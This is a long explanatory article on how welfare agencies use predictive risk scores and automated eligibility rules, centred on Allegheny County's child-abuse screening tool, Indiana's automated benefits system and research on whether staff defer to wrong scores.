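# Deference to risk scores and automated decisions in public welfare

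## What is a risk score in welfare, and what counts as deferring to one?

Many child-protection and benefit agencies now use statistical scores or automated rules to decide whom to investigate, whom to pay and whom to accuse of fraud. A risk score is a number that ranks a person or family by the predicted chance of a recorded event, such as a child's removal from home. Agencies adopt scores because officials have more records than they can read and two officials with the same file often decide differently. Critics worry that both officials and the people being scored will accept the number without question, and that any prejudice that shaped the old records will pass unchecked into new decisions. Evidence can show how far this happens, but it is hard to interpret without distinguishing the several different events that "the worker followed the score" can describe.

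### From case records to a number

A predictive risk model is a statistical model that is fitted to past administrative records and produces a risk score. One of the best documented is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which child-abuse hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used since 2016.

No agency has a full record of abuse, so the developers of such a model train it to predict a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for the harm that matters. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describe the second version of the county's model, which predicts whether a court will order a child's removal from home within two years of a report. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The developers dropped that outcome, partly because people repeatedly phone the hotline about families in custody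 disputes, and those families could score high on it. They concede that the removal model may be predicting how the child-protection system responds to a family rather than the danger to the child. As a check, they compared scores with hospital records. The odds of treatment for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high after a high-risk report as after other reports, so the score has a modest connection with harm. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, nonetheless presents the score as an estimate of the chance of "harm within two years" and doesn't mention the proxy.

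The developers built the model from 45,801 records from 2010 to 2014, each covering one child in one investigated report. Each record had 451 variables, including ages, earlier reports, months in the county jail and juvenile probation. The developers fitted the model on 70% of the records and tested it on the rest. They used LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of weak predictors to zero, which left 126 variables in the model. Given one child whom a court later removed from home and one whom it did not, the model ranks the removed child higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random ranking.

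When a new report arrives, the software calculates each child's predicted chance of being removed from home and converts it into a score from 1 to 20. Each score holds 5% of the child records, so a 20 means only that the child's predicted chance is in the top 5%. In the test data, courts removed about 55% of the children with a score of 20 within two years. The hotline worker sees only the highest score of any child on the report. A report that names four children therefore has four chances at a high score, which helps explain why 24% of reports fell into the county's high-risk group (a score above 17 and a child aged 16 or under) when the top three scores hold only 15% of child records. In the test data, fewer than half of the high-risk reports ended in a removal, and nearly half of the reports that did end in one were outside the high-risk group.

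Managers, not the model, set the cutoffs for risk groups. In 2019, Allegheny County's low-risk group included reports with a score below 11 in which every child was at least 12 years old. By 2024, it included reports with a score of 12 or less in which every child was at least seven (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). A change in the cutoffs can therefore move a family into a different group even if its circumstances stay the same.

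### Support, defaults and automated decisions

How much a score matters depends on how the agency uses it. In decision support, an official sees the output and formally makes the decision. Allegheny handled most reports this way in 2019. For the 72% in neither the high-risk nor the low-risk group, the worker saw a number on a coloured bar and was free to screen the report in (send it for investigation) or screen it out (close it without investigation).

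A default is a stronger arrangement because rejecting the system's recommendation takes more work than accepting it. For high-risk reports, the county's software preselects investigation, and a supervisor who wants to close the report must enter an override with a written justification. Under the rules in force in 2024, the worker no longer sees a number for these reports, only the label "high-risk protocol". Supervisors still make the decision, and according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, they override the defaults regularly.

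An automated decision takes effect without an official judging the individual case, although legal definitions of the term vary. For example, a computer might compare a claimant's reported earnings with tax records, find a gap and send a demand for repayment. If a clerk has to click "confirm" before the letter goes out, the system is formally decision support. In practice, it may still amount to an automated decision, depending on what the clerk does before clicking.

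Predictive scores also differ from fixed eligibility rules, which computers have long applied. A rule such as "no payment above a monthly income of $2,000" makes no prediction. A claimant whom it wrongly excludes can usually point to the mistake, whether a false income figure or a rule that the agency misread. A parent with a score of 19 may have no mistake to point to, because every input can be correct even when the child is safe. The score describes families with similar records, and this family is one of the exceptions.

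Many agencies without a predictive model would use a checklist rather than unaided judgement. About two thirds of US states use some version of Structured Decision Making, a set of risk checklists that caseworkers fill in by hand. Caseworkers can defer to a checklist too, but they can also adjust their answers to get the result they already had in mind. This is harder to do with a model that takes its inputs directly from a database.

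### Too much trust, too little, and the selective kind

An official defers to a system's output by adopting it as their decision without checking it, because the system produced it. The person the output concerns can also defer, by accepting it on the same basis. The best-studied form of deference is automation bias, which means following an automated output despite available information that shows it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of Allegheny County's hotline staff, divides automation bias into two kinds of error. An error of omission is a failure to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a hotline worker closes a report with a score of 3 although the caller described a toddler left alone overnight. An error of commission is action on a false alarm, as when a benefits officer stops a payment after a fraud flag although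 the payslips that explain the discrepancy are already in the file.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault of discounting an algorithm's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. A caseworker who once saw a harmless family score 20 may dismiss high scores for months, and so overlook some children whom the model ranked correctly.

Selective adherence means following algorithmic advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person being judged. For example, a fraud investigator might accept a high-risk flag on a claimant with a foreign surname but double-check the same flag on a claimant called Smith. His overall acceptance rate would hide this difference. If he accepts five in ten flags for one group and one in ten for another, and both groups have the same number of flags, his overall rate is three in ten, which looks like healthy scepticism.

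Research on automation bias began in aviation and then spread to medicine. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flight task, half of them with a computer aid that announced events. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was not. The aided students still handled more events correctly overall (88.67 against 83.68), so an aid can be worth having even if it creates new errors. In medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed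 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings from a supposed AI system. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of correct answers fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. More accurate software does not remove the problem, because people who work with highly accurate aids are less able to catch the failures that remain, as *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes.

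These results may not carry over to welfare. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias has used diagnostic tasks, where a gauge or a biopsy can show whether the machine was wrong. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly asked people to forecast something, such as a student's grades or a defendant's rearrest. Screening a report of maltreatment is largely a forecast, so screeners might be as likely to trust scores too little as too much.

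### Who defers

Both front-line officials and the agency itself can defer to a risk score. The agency's managers may buy a model and set the cut-offs without testing either on local cases, or treat an output as proof once a claimant disputes it. They also influence how their staff use scores. People examine a decision more thoroughly when they expect to answer for it, according to *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on organisational responsibility for decision support. An agency that requires a written reason for overriding a score, but not for following it, asks staff for that care only when they override.

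The people being judged can also defer to a score or automated decision. A claimant who receives a demand for repayment and pays because they assume the computer must be right is deferring. A claimant who pays because an appeal would cost more than the debt is not deferring, and neither is a parent under investigation who never learns that a score existed. None of the three attempts contestation, which means any effort to have a decision changed, by complaint, review, appeal or lawsuit. In experiments on "citizens", the participants are usually members of the public who weigh algorithmic advice about a stranger. They do not risk a debt or the loss of a child, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how claimants or parents respond to decisions about themselves.

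### Why agreement is not deference

In an invented example, a hotline worker handles 100 reports. She writes down whether she would investigate each one, then sees whether the score points towards investigation, then makes her final decision. Her first decision matches the score in 70 reports. She changes her decision in six of the other 30.

| The 30 reports where her first view differed | Score right | Score wrong | Total |
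|---|---|---|---|
| She switched to the score | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| She kept her own view | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Total | 18 | 12 | 30 |

Her final decisions agree with the score in 76 of 100 reports. In 70 of those, she had reached the same answer on her own. In the other 30 reports she first disagreed with the score, and she changed her decision to match it in six. The 76% figure alone can therefore make the score seem more influential than it was. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experimental paper on reliance, calls that figure the agreement fraction and calls the share of disagreements in which she switched (6 in 30, or 20%) the switch fraction.

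Over-reliance is narrower still, because it counts only the reports where the score was wrong. The score was wrong in 12 of the 30 disputed reports and she followed it in four, so her over-reliance is 4 in 12. Where it was right, she followed it in only 2 of 18. She would have been right in 12 of the 30 with no score at all, was right in ten with it, and would have been right in 18 if she had always followed it. The score was more accurate than she was on these reports, and she mostly ignored it, but it still made her slightly less accurate because she followed it more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

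Real people seem to do better than she does, but not by much. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets. When correct advice contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted it in 34% of cases, and they rejected incorrect advice in 80%. Most of the tasks involved medical images, product reviews, or fake videos and headlines. In the task closest to welfare, lay people predicted rearrests.

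A rate of deference can look very different depending on the denominator. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians gave up their own correct decision for a computer's wrong one in 6% of cases, which sounds mild. The invented worker did so in only 4% of her cases, but those were a third of the disputed cases where the score was wrong. Definitions of over-reliance also vary. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten counted any wrong decision that matched wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Suppose the worker and the score were both wrong in ten of the 70 reports on which they agreed from the start. By that measure, she over-relied on the score in 14 of the 22 reports where it was wrong, or 64%, even though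 the score did not cause ten of those 14 errors.

Even when she switches, she may not be deferring to the score. She may reread the file because the score is high and find an earlier removal she had overlooked. The score influenced her, but she checked it. Deference can also occur among the 70. If the score matches her hunch, she may skip the phone call that would have shown both were wrong.

### What each kind of study can measure

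Agency records contain the score and the final decision, so a researcher can calculate how often officials agree with the score and how often they override it. The records do not contain the official's first view, so the researcher cannot use them to distinguish the worker above from a colleague who never opens the file. Comparing decisions before and after a tool's introduction gives a better measure of the tool's influence, if the researcher works out what the earlier cases would have scored and if nothing else changed in the meantime.

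A randomised trial removes that second worry by showing staff the score for some cases and withholding it for others, then measuring its average influence. Berger and colleagues use the same logic for datasets that lack workers' first views, dividing the actual change by the possible change. If 60 of 100 workers would close a report unaided, and 45 of 100 close it after seeing a high score, the number has fallen by 15 out of a possible 60. The method cannot identify which workers changed their decisions, and shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

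Experiments that record a person's first view before showing them the advice can measure agreement, influence and, where the right answer is known, over-reliance. When participants give a rating instead of a yes or no, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first rating towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists this measure alongside the switch fraction.

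Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 recorded participants' initial answers and 20 relied on novices, mostly lay people or crowd workers. Participants who have just committed to an answer may also defend their view harder than a busy official who sees the score straight away.

Over-reliance is difficult to measure outside the laboratory because outcomes rarely prove a forecast wrong. Nearly half of children who score 20 stay at home, so one child staying at home does not refute the score. Researchers need another way to identify wrong scores, and software faults occasionally provide one. De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare the scores that Allegheny staff saw with those the model should have produced from correct inputs. Their data show whether staff as a group followed the faulty scores, but not what any one worker thought before seeing them.

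None of these designs shows why an official followed a score or whether she checked it first. To find out, researchers have to watch officials at work and interview them. They have to interview claimants too, because appeal records count the people who contested a decision but don't show whether the others believed the computer or could not face the paperwork.

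## What did Virginia Eubanks find in Indiana and Allegheny County?

Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist at the University at Albany, spent several years studying automated welfare systems and interviewing the staff and families who dealt with them. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), she argues that these systems continue the work of the nineteenth-century poorhouse by discouraging poor people from seeking help and punishing those who break the rules. Most of her argument concerns the systems' data and rules. The part about deference relies mainly on evidence from one county's child-abuse hotline.

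### Three cases in order of difficulty

Eubanks's book covers automated benefit decisions in Indiana, a housing register in Los Angeles and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. She told Adler-Bell (2018), in an interview titled *The High-Tech Poorhouse*, that she starts with the people a system targets, although winning their trust takes longer than interviewing administrators. She also interviewed caseworkers, managers and designers, and spent a year reporting on the Allegheny tool.

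Eubanks arranged the cases so that each would be harder to condemn than the last. Few readers defend Indiana's system. Allegheny County had done most of what critics of algorithms ask for: it involved the public in the design, kept control of the tool and published a good deal about it. In *Virginia Eubanks, Automating Inequality* (Davidow, Eubanks and McCorduck, 2018), an online discussion of her book, she described the Los Angeles and Allegheny systems as some of the best in use. She reasons that if a careful agency's tool still harms poor families, better design won't solve the problem. Allegheny is therefore a demanding test of her thesis, but three hand-picked systems can't show how common such harm is.

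Eubanks traces the systems to a political fight. Around 1970, welfare recipients won Supreme Court cases that gave them a right to due process and stopped caseworkers from raiding women's homes to look for a man. In her account, agencies then turned to computers to detect fraud and tighten eligibility. By her figures, the share of Americans below the poverty line who received cash assistance fell from almost half in about 1973 to 30% a decade later and less than 10% by 2018. The timing fits her account, but politicians also cut the programmes directly, so it doesn't show how much of the fall was due to computers. In *The Unfeeling State*, a largely admiring review, Fourcade (2019) asks whether the fault lies with automation or with how the United States treats its poor. A mistaken refusal of health cover, for example, could hardly happen in a country that covers everyone.

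### Indiana: how a mistake became a refusal to cooperate

In 2006, Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, signed a ten-year, $1.4 billion contract with IBM, Affiliated Computer Services and other companies to automate eligibility decisions for the state's welfare programmes. Eubanks described the change in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Algorithms Worsen Inequality*. A local caseworker had been responsible for each family's case. Under the contract, people filled in long online forms, mostly without help, and dealt with regional call centres whose staff handled separate tasks instead of whole cases.

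The companies had little financial reason to get decisions right. According to Eubanks, the contract measured how quickly the call centres responded but not how accurately they decided eligibility. A call centre could therefore meet its target even if it wrongly refused many callers.

An error on a form usually led to a refusal for "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility". The same wording was used whether the applicant had left a line blank or the state or a contractor had made a mistake. Applicants were blamed in every case without being told what the error was, and they no longer had a caseworker to help find it.

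In 2008, Indiana ordered Omega Young, who received Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), to prove again that she was eligible. She phoned a call centre to explain that chemotherapy for cancer would make her miss the appointment. Her message never reached the eligibility system, according to New America's *Dismantling the Digital Poorhouse*. The system recorded a failure to cooperate even though she had called, and she lost her food stamps, health cover and transport to medical appointments. She appealed but died on 1 March 2009, and Eubanks told NPR that the appeal succeeded the next day.

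Russell Prywata's *Book review automating inequality* reports from the book that Indiana refused more than a million applications in three years, a steep increase, and that the new system's error rate also rose sharply. Not all of the refusals were mistakes, since some applicants were ineligible. Some households probably applied more than once, and the recession that began in late 2007 would have brought more applications under any system. The rise in errors is therefore better evidence against automation than the number of refusals.

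The system applied eligibility rules to records that were sometimes wrong. It made no predictions, so nobody had to be swayed by one. The worker who took Young's call had information that contradicted the record, but no way to use it to change the decision. The state then treated the record as true until an appeal overturned it. An agency can defer to a system in this way even if every employee distrusts the computer.

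Eubanks says that most people who are told they are ineligible don't apply again. Her example is Lindsey Kidwell, who lost Medicaid during the automation, fought the decision and won her benefits back. Years later, after a divorce, Kidwell thought she probably qualified again but refused to apply because the earlier experience had been so bad. She was avoiding the process rather than deferring to the system, which she had already proved wrong once.

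The governor cancelled the contract after three years, and IBM sued for breach. IBM initially won about $50 million, on top of the $437 million it had already collected. In 2017, a court awarded Indiana $78 million instead, and IBM appealed, according to *Let Them Eat Efficiency* in Issues in Science and Technology.

The Los Angeles register, which dates from 2013, uses a survey to score how vulnerable homeless people are and matches them with scarce housing. Eubanks objects that the survey asks people to admit to crimes, that police can obtain some of the answers without a warrant, and that time in jail counts as housing and so can lower a person's score.

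### The Allegheny tool in its first months

Eubanks visited Allegheny County's hotline in late November 2016, about three months after staff began using the screening tool. She describes the visit in *A Child Abuse Prediction Model Fails Poor Families* (2018), Wired's excerpt from her book. The hotline received about 15,000 reports a year. For each one, a screener questioned the caller and searched county databases, court records and social media. The screener then rated the risk to the child and the child's immediate safety before clicking a button to see the score.

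The score came from the county's data warehouse, which combines records from child welfare, the jail, drug treatment, mental health services, public benefits, schools and other sources. Eubanks says it holds more than a billion records, about 800 for every resident. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported 640 million records on about a million people. The designers had picked 131 indicators in these records that correlated with their measures of maltreatment. By Eubanks's count, a quarter of the indicators directly measured poverty, because they recorded use of programmes open only to people on low incomes. Another quarter recorded contact with juvenile probation or with the child-welfare agency itself.

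This first version of the tool predicted two proxy outcomes: whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county screened the report out, and whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county screened it in. The screener saw only the higher of the two scores, so a child who scored 6 for foster care and 15 for another report would appear as a 15. The screener couldn't tell from that number which outcome the tool was predicting.

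The two outcomes differ greatly in seriousness. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) reports that, among children in screened-out reports from 2010 to 2014, 53% had another report within two years and only 5% entered foster care. Another report is so common among these children that it does little to identify which of them are in danger.

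Eubanks had another objection to using the higher score. A 2010 study had found that people in the county reported Black and biracial families three and a half times as often as white families. Averaging the two predictions might have let the judgement of investigators and judges offset some of the callers' bias. Under the designers' rule, a high predicted likelihood of another report was enough by itself to produce a high score.

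The tool guided decisions on only some reports. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation within 24 hours when someone alleges abuse or severe neglect, and such allegations made up 17% of the county's reports in 2015. Staff had a choice only about the rest, which involved less severe allegations. For those reports, a score of 18 or more triggered what the county called a mandatory screen-in, although a supervisor could override it.

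### Stephen and Krzysztof

At the hotline, Eubanks and a screener named Pat Gordon tried to guess how the tool would score two boys, both white and poor.

The mother of six-year-old Stephen had told her therapist that someone had left him outside on the porch in early November, that he had begun to act out, and that she feared he had been abused. The therapist reported her. A screener closed the report because leaving a crying child on a porch isn't abuse or neglect under Pennsylvania law. A week later, a worker at a homelessness agency reported that Stephen was dirty and that his mother was rumoured to use drugs. The family had no other record with the child-welfare agency.

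A case manager on a health visit found Krzysztof, 14, wearing several layers of clothes in a cold house that smelled of pet urine and had a broken window and door. He slept on the couch. His family had a long history with county programmes.

Gordon and Eubanks agreed that neither boy seemed in immediate danger, though two reports about Stephen in two weeks worried Gordon. Eubanks guessed 4 for Stephen and 6 for Krzysztof. The tool gave Stephen a 5 and Krzysztof a 14, exactly as Gordon had predicted.

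Eubanks argues that the gap between the two scores shows that the tool mostly counts how many public services a family has used. Krzysztof's family had the longer record and the higher score, which fits her reading but doesn't show that either score was wrong. The tool estimated the chance of an official event over the next two years, and a family with a long record may well be more likely to have another report, even if the boy is safe tonight. But a screener has to decide partly on whether he is safe tonight. Neither score reached 18, so staff would still have made the decision in both cases.

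In December 2018, the county replaced this version with the model that predicts only removal from home, which also used different data sources and a new display. Eubanks's complaint about the higher of two scores no longer applied, but her wider complaint about the records still did. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* objects that the tool uses criminal and behavioural-health records, and that some of its inputs are facts about the past that a family can never change.

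### Does the score measure risk or poverty?

Eubanks's argument has four premises. The data mainly cover people who use public services. The model predicts other people's decisions rather than harm to children. The score looks objective, which hides the choices behind it. Finally, staff begin to doubt their own judgment when it differs from the score. If all four hold, prejudice in the old records can affect a new family without anyone stopping it.

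The evidence for a gap in the data is strong. The tool can use records of a mother's treatment for drinking if she went to a county clinic, but not if she paid a private one. Erin Dalton, who ran the county's data office, told Eubanks that "we definitely oversample the poor" and that she would love to have private insurance data but was unlikely to get it. The warehouse also covers people who aren't poor, however. Eubanks's own figures imply a population of about 1.25 million, so a million people on file would be most of the county, even if some have moved away or died. The bias lies in how much the county knows about each person. It might hold only school records for one child, but 15 years of benefits, treatment and jail records for another child's parents.

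More records don't necessarily mean a higher score. Allegheny County made this point on 31 January 2018 in a public reply correcting what its Department of Human Services calls "numerous inaccuracies" in the book. It said that receiving public services lowered the score for 45% of families. Eubanks (2018) responded two weeks later that services must therefore raise the score for the other 55%. Oh (2020) points out in *An Ethical and Technical Evaluation of the Use of Machine Learning Models* that this doesn't follow, because services may make no difference for some of those families.

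Oh also finds that the county's answer did not address Eubanks's complaint, which was about families who have the same troubles but different records. Even if receiving food stamps lowers one poor family's score relative to another's, both may score higher than a wealthier family whose drinking or depression never entered a county database. To test this, a researcher would need to know what the tool does when the service records are missing. The county had published its list of variables but not their weights, and Eubanks says it refused her request for them. Without the weights, outsiders couldn't tell which variables raised a score and which lowered it.

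Oh also argues that a higher score isn't necessarily a disadvantage. An investigation that finds a child in danger helps that child, and if the county has more data about poor families, its scores for them may be more accurate. This is a fair reply to the claim that every extra investigation does harm. But it depends on being able to tell justified investigations from unjustified ones, and the usual test is whether the child later entered foster care.

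Eubanks objects to the proxies because they depend on people's decisions. Caseworkers and judges decide on foster placement, and a neighbour or teacher decides whether to make another report. If officials remove poor children more readily than equally endangered rich ones, a model that learns from their decisions will score poor families higher, and later removals will seem to confirm those scores. Three quarters of child-welfare investigations concern neglect, which can be hard to distinguish from lack of money. The designers chose proxies because recorded deaths and near-deaths are too rare to support a model. Their later comparison with hospital injuries suggests that the score captures some real danger, but it can't show how much of the rest of the score reflects poverty.

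### Does the number look more certain than it is?

Eubanks writes that the tool hides "a thousand invisible human choices" behind apparent objectivity. Someone had to decide which outcomes to predict, which records to use and how high a score should lead to an investigation. In her view, the tool moved discretion in child protection from the mostly working-class women who answered the phones to a team of economists and data analysts.

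The decisions certainly moved, but it is harder to say whether the score hides them from the people who use it. The screen that displayed the score carried a notice that the system was not meant to make child-welfare decisions. But it also showed the score on a coloured thermometer, which a screener in a hurry is more likely to look at than the notice.

*Humans as blackboxes, machines as transparent* (Carrigan, 2019) quotes Eubanks on the administrators and technologists she met, who told her that nobody can know what goes on in a caseworker's head without using data to find patterns in the decisions. Eubanks found this view "deeply troubling". Both sides have a point. A manager can ask a screener for her reasons, but her answer may not truly explain her decision. A statistical model always gives the same result for the same inputs, but a parent who doesn't know the weights can't see why.

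County managers trusted the tool because they thought it improved on the decisions of unaided staff, not because they thought it was free of bias. Dalton told Eubanks that all the county's data systems were biased but that the data could still help protect children. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed with its outside ethicists that, because the tool was more accurate than current decisions, not using it would raise significant ethical issues.

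One of the county's main arguments for the tool was that staff had previously been closing 27% of the highest-risk reports and investigating 48% of the lowest-risk ones. "Highest-risk" here apparently means the reports that the model scores highest. The figures show that staff disagreed with the model, which was a mistake only if the model was right. The designers had some grounds for believing it was, since they had tested its predictions against later placements. Even so, an agency that counts disagreement with a score as staff error has begun to treat the score as the correct answer.

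### What she saw of deference

The book's most direct evidence of deference is that some screeners asked to revise their own risk ratings after seeing the model's score. They had to enter a rating before they could see the score, and the software then stopped them from changing that rating. The county intended this to protect their independent judgement, and it refused the request. Eubanks took the request to mean that the screeners believed the model was "less fallible than human screeners", in a passage that Oh quotes.

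Eubanks may be right, but the request has other possible explanations. When a screener's assessment clashed with the score, the case went to a supervisor for discussion, so a screener who could change her rating would avoid an awkward conversation. Or she might have reread the file after seeing a high score and found something she had missed.

Eubanks also argues that the tool was training staff to predict its score instead of the danger to the child. The designers did want the model to "inform, train and improve" staff decisions, and Gordon had predicted both boys' scores exactly. But she had also agreed that Krzysztof faced little immediate danger, and she still expected a 14. She could predict the model's score while judging the danger differently, and that skill is useful to anyone who has to decide when to ignore the score.

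Gordon's other remarks suggest that she did not defer to the score. She told Eubanks that she worried about low scores in serious cases, such as a child with a broken growth plate, an injury that strongly suggests abuse. The law would probably have required an investigation in that case whatever the score, but her worry shows that she did not take a low score as proof of safety. She also said that the screeners weren't looking for the tool to do their job and that she hoped the people "downtown" understood this. Supervisors in Allegheny overrode about a quarter of the mandatory screen-ins in the early period, so Fourcade's review overstates the situation there when it describes the book's front-line worker as someone who "second-guesses herself" and can no longer override the algorithm.

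Eubanks had also written that a high enough score "automatically triggers an investigation", which the county called false. She replied that an investigation is automatic if it will go ahead unless a supervisor stops it. The county had described these high-scoring reports on its own web page as ones that "must be investigated", so her wording was no stronger than the county's. The dispute matters because a supervisor who doubts a high score may still let the investigation go ahead for lack of time to justify an override.

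Eubanks also quoted the county as saying that 30% of the cases with the highest scores were "thrown out as baseless", which she took as a sign of serious error in the tool. If supervisors threw those cases out before an investigation, the figure is also evidence that they did not simply defer to the score. If investigators closed them afterwards, the figure is no evidence about whether hotline staff deferred, and little evidence about whether investigators did, because the county doesn't show investigators the score.

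A visit like hers can uncover things that no database of final decisions contains, such as the request to revise ratings or Gordon's fear that managers misunderstood the tool. It can't show how often screeners changed their minds because of a score, or what they would have decided without one. Gordon was also talking to a writer sitting beside her, which may have made her more careful or more critical than usual. Three months was also early, since staff may come to trust a tool as they get used to it, or trust it less as they see it fail. Nor could interviews measure the tool's effect on racial gaps, which later studies found had narrowed.

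A survey of the screeners from about the same time suggests that Gordon's colleagues varied widely in how much they used the score. Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm the county hired to evaluate the launch, conducted the survey two months afterward. Oh reports that just over 40% said they consistently used the score to inform their recommendations, while 31% said they rarely or never used it. The screeners were describing their own behavior, and people may not notice how much a number has influenced them.

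Rhema Vaithianathan, the economist who led the design team, told Eubanks in February 2017, "I want the model to be slightly undermined by the call screeners." She hoped that a screener who saw a score of 20 beside a trivial allegation would conclude only that the family had a history. Oh objects that the designers never explained how screeners should weigh a score that conflicted with their own assessment. All 18 screeners interviewed for the evaluation felt adequately prepared to use the tool, so he blames the design rather than a lack of training. He thinks that when a tool produces a verdict on the family, screeners have to choose between that verdict and their own, and that a tool meant to inform them should be built differently.

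## Do Allegheny County's call screeners follow the score when it is wrong?

For more than two years after Allegheny County launched its screening tool, a software fault made the tool display wrong scores for many families. The fault let researchers study what staff decide when the score is wrong, which Eubanks could not see on her visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to run such a test on purpose, because it would mean giving false information to people who decide whether to check on a child.

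### Two scores for each report

When a screener ran the tool, the software looked up the family in the county's databases. Some lookups wrongly returned zero, so the model might treat a child with four earlier reports as having none. Records also changed as cases developed, for example when staff named a different adult as the alleged perpetrator, but these changes probably affected the scores less. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the lookup fault lasted until February 2019 and that the screeners did not know about it.

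Each report therefore has a shown score, which the screener saw, and a recalculated score, which the model produces from the correct records. If staff simply follow the tool, they should treat all reports with the same shown score alike, but if they also read the records, their decisions should be closer to the recalculated score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied reports from January 2015 to December 2017, 19 months before the launch and 17 months after it. They left out reports that had no score, reports that the law required the county to investigate, and reports on families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports on which staff had a choice. They could not recreate the fault for the period before the launch, so they used recalculated scores to compare decisions before and after the launch.

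### What staff did with the wrong scores

Staff took the tool into account when choosing which families to investigate. After the launch, they screened in 71% of the highest-risk reports, where the recalculated score for foster placement was 18 or more, up from 58% before. They screened in fewer low-risk and moderate-risk reports. The overall share they screened in stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many families as it has the staff to visit.

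Staff screened in only 66% of the reports that the tool labelled "mandatory", although a supervisor had to approve every decision to close one. When the fault had caused the label, they screened in 57%.

The difference was larger in the middle of the scale. Among reports with a shown score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher than the shown one, and about 30% of the rest. They screened in around 30% of the reports with the lowest shown scores, but a very small share of those with the lowest recalculated scores. Staff evidently used information besides the shown score, and it kept them from closing many reports that the tool had wrongly scored as low-risk.

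Staff did less to correct scores that were too high. They screened in these reports for investigation about as often as reports for which the same score was correct, except in the top band, where they screened in fewer. Cheng and Chouldechova later studied 14,475 reports, controlling for the type of allegation, the supervisor and other details. Compared with a correct score of the same value, a score that was too low was associated with a screen-in rate 12 percentage points higher, and a score that was too high with a rate only about four points lower.

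De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff may find underestimates easier to spot, or may worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a safe one. Underestimates could be easier to spot because a long history in the file plainly contradicts a score of 4. A thin file is weaker evidence against a score of 14, since the screener may assume that the score reflects something she hasn't found. Judges in Maryland showed the opposite pattern in a study they cite by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012). When clerical errors made the recommended sentence for a violent offence too short, judges became more lenient, but they tended to discount recommendations that were too long. People may resist a wrong recommendation mainly when following it would lead to the mistake they fear most.

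### Is the recalculated score the right answer?

The recalculated score is only a benchmark, since the model can be wrong about a child even when the records are correct. Suppose a screener closes a report with a recalculated score of 19 because the caller is a former partner with a grudge. Her decision counts as an error by this benchmark, though it may well be right.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could partly check this because they knew what happened after caseworkers visited the families. Among investigated reports with a shown score of 11 to 15, caseworkers accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, compared with 15% of the others. Caseworkers don't see the score, so they were not deferring to it. But they do see much of the family history that the model uses, so a misleading record could affect both their decisions and the score.

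This check also leaves out the families whose reports staff closed. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, tried to cover both groups in a study for the county. After the tool launched, the share of investigated children for whom caseworkers took further action or someone made another report within 60 days rose, although part of this gain faded. Among children whose reports staff closed, the share with no new report within 60 days may have fallen slightly. Introducing the tool therefore seems to have improved how staff chose whom to investigate, at least at first, but not how they chose which reports to close.

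The fault also did not affect families at random, which is a harder problem. A lookup that wrongly returns zero can change a family's score only if the true count is above zero, so the fault would mostly have affected families with long records. When De-Arteaga and colleagues revised their study in 2022, they found they could predict the size of the error moderately well from the other facts of a case.

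The revision covers 23,626 reports and compares those with the same recalculated score, controlling for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The odds of a screen-in were about 1.7 times as high for underestimated reports as for correctly scored ones. A lower displayed score can hardly have caused more investigations, so these families must have differed in some way that the recalculated score doesn't capture. Caseworkers' decisions also suggest this, since underestimated reports, once investigated, had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case.

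So staff may not have noticed that any score was wrong. A screener who decided from the file without looking at the score would have produced much the same pattern. The results show that staff didn't simply follow the score, but not how much the wrong scores influenced them. For example, if staff screened in 60% of reports whose scores were too low, they might have screened in 70% had the tool displayed the correct scores.

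One result suggests that the score had little influence on staff. Among reports that should have had the mandatory label, staff screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. But if the fault caused the largest errors for families with the most serious problems, the seriousness of those cases could have offset the effect of a low score.

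### The missing label and the mistaken one

The revision also makes it harder to say what caused the rise in high-risk screen-ins. It uses a different and larger set of reports than the original study, and its rates are higher throughout. After the launch, the overall screen-in rate fell from 63% to 57%, while the rate for reports that qualified for the mandatory label rose from 65% to 77%. The fault removed the label from 1,958 of the 2,849 post-launch reports that should have had it, but staff screened in those reports about as often as the ones that kept it.

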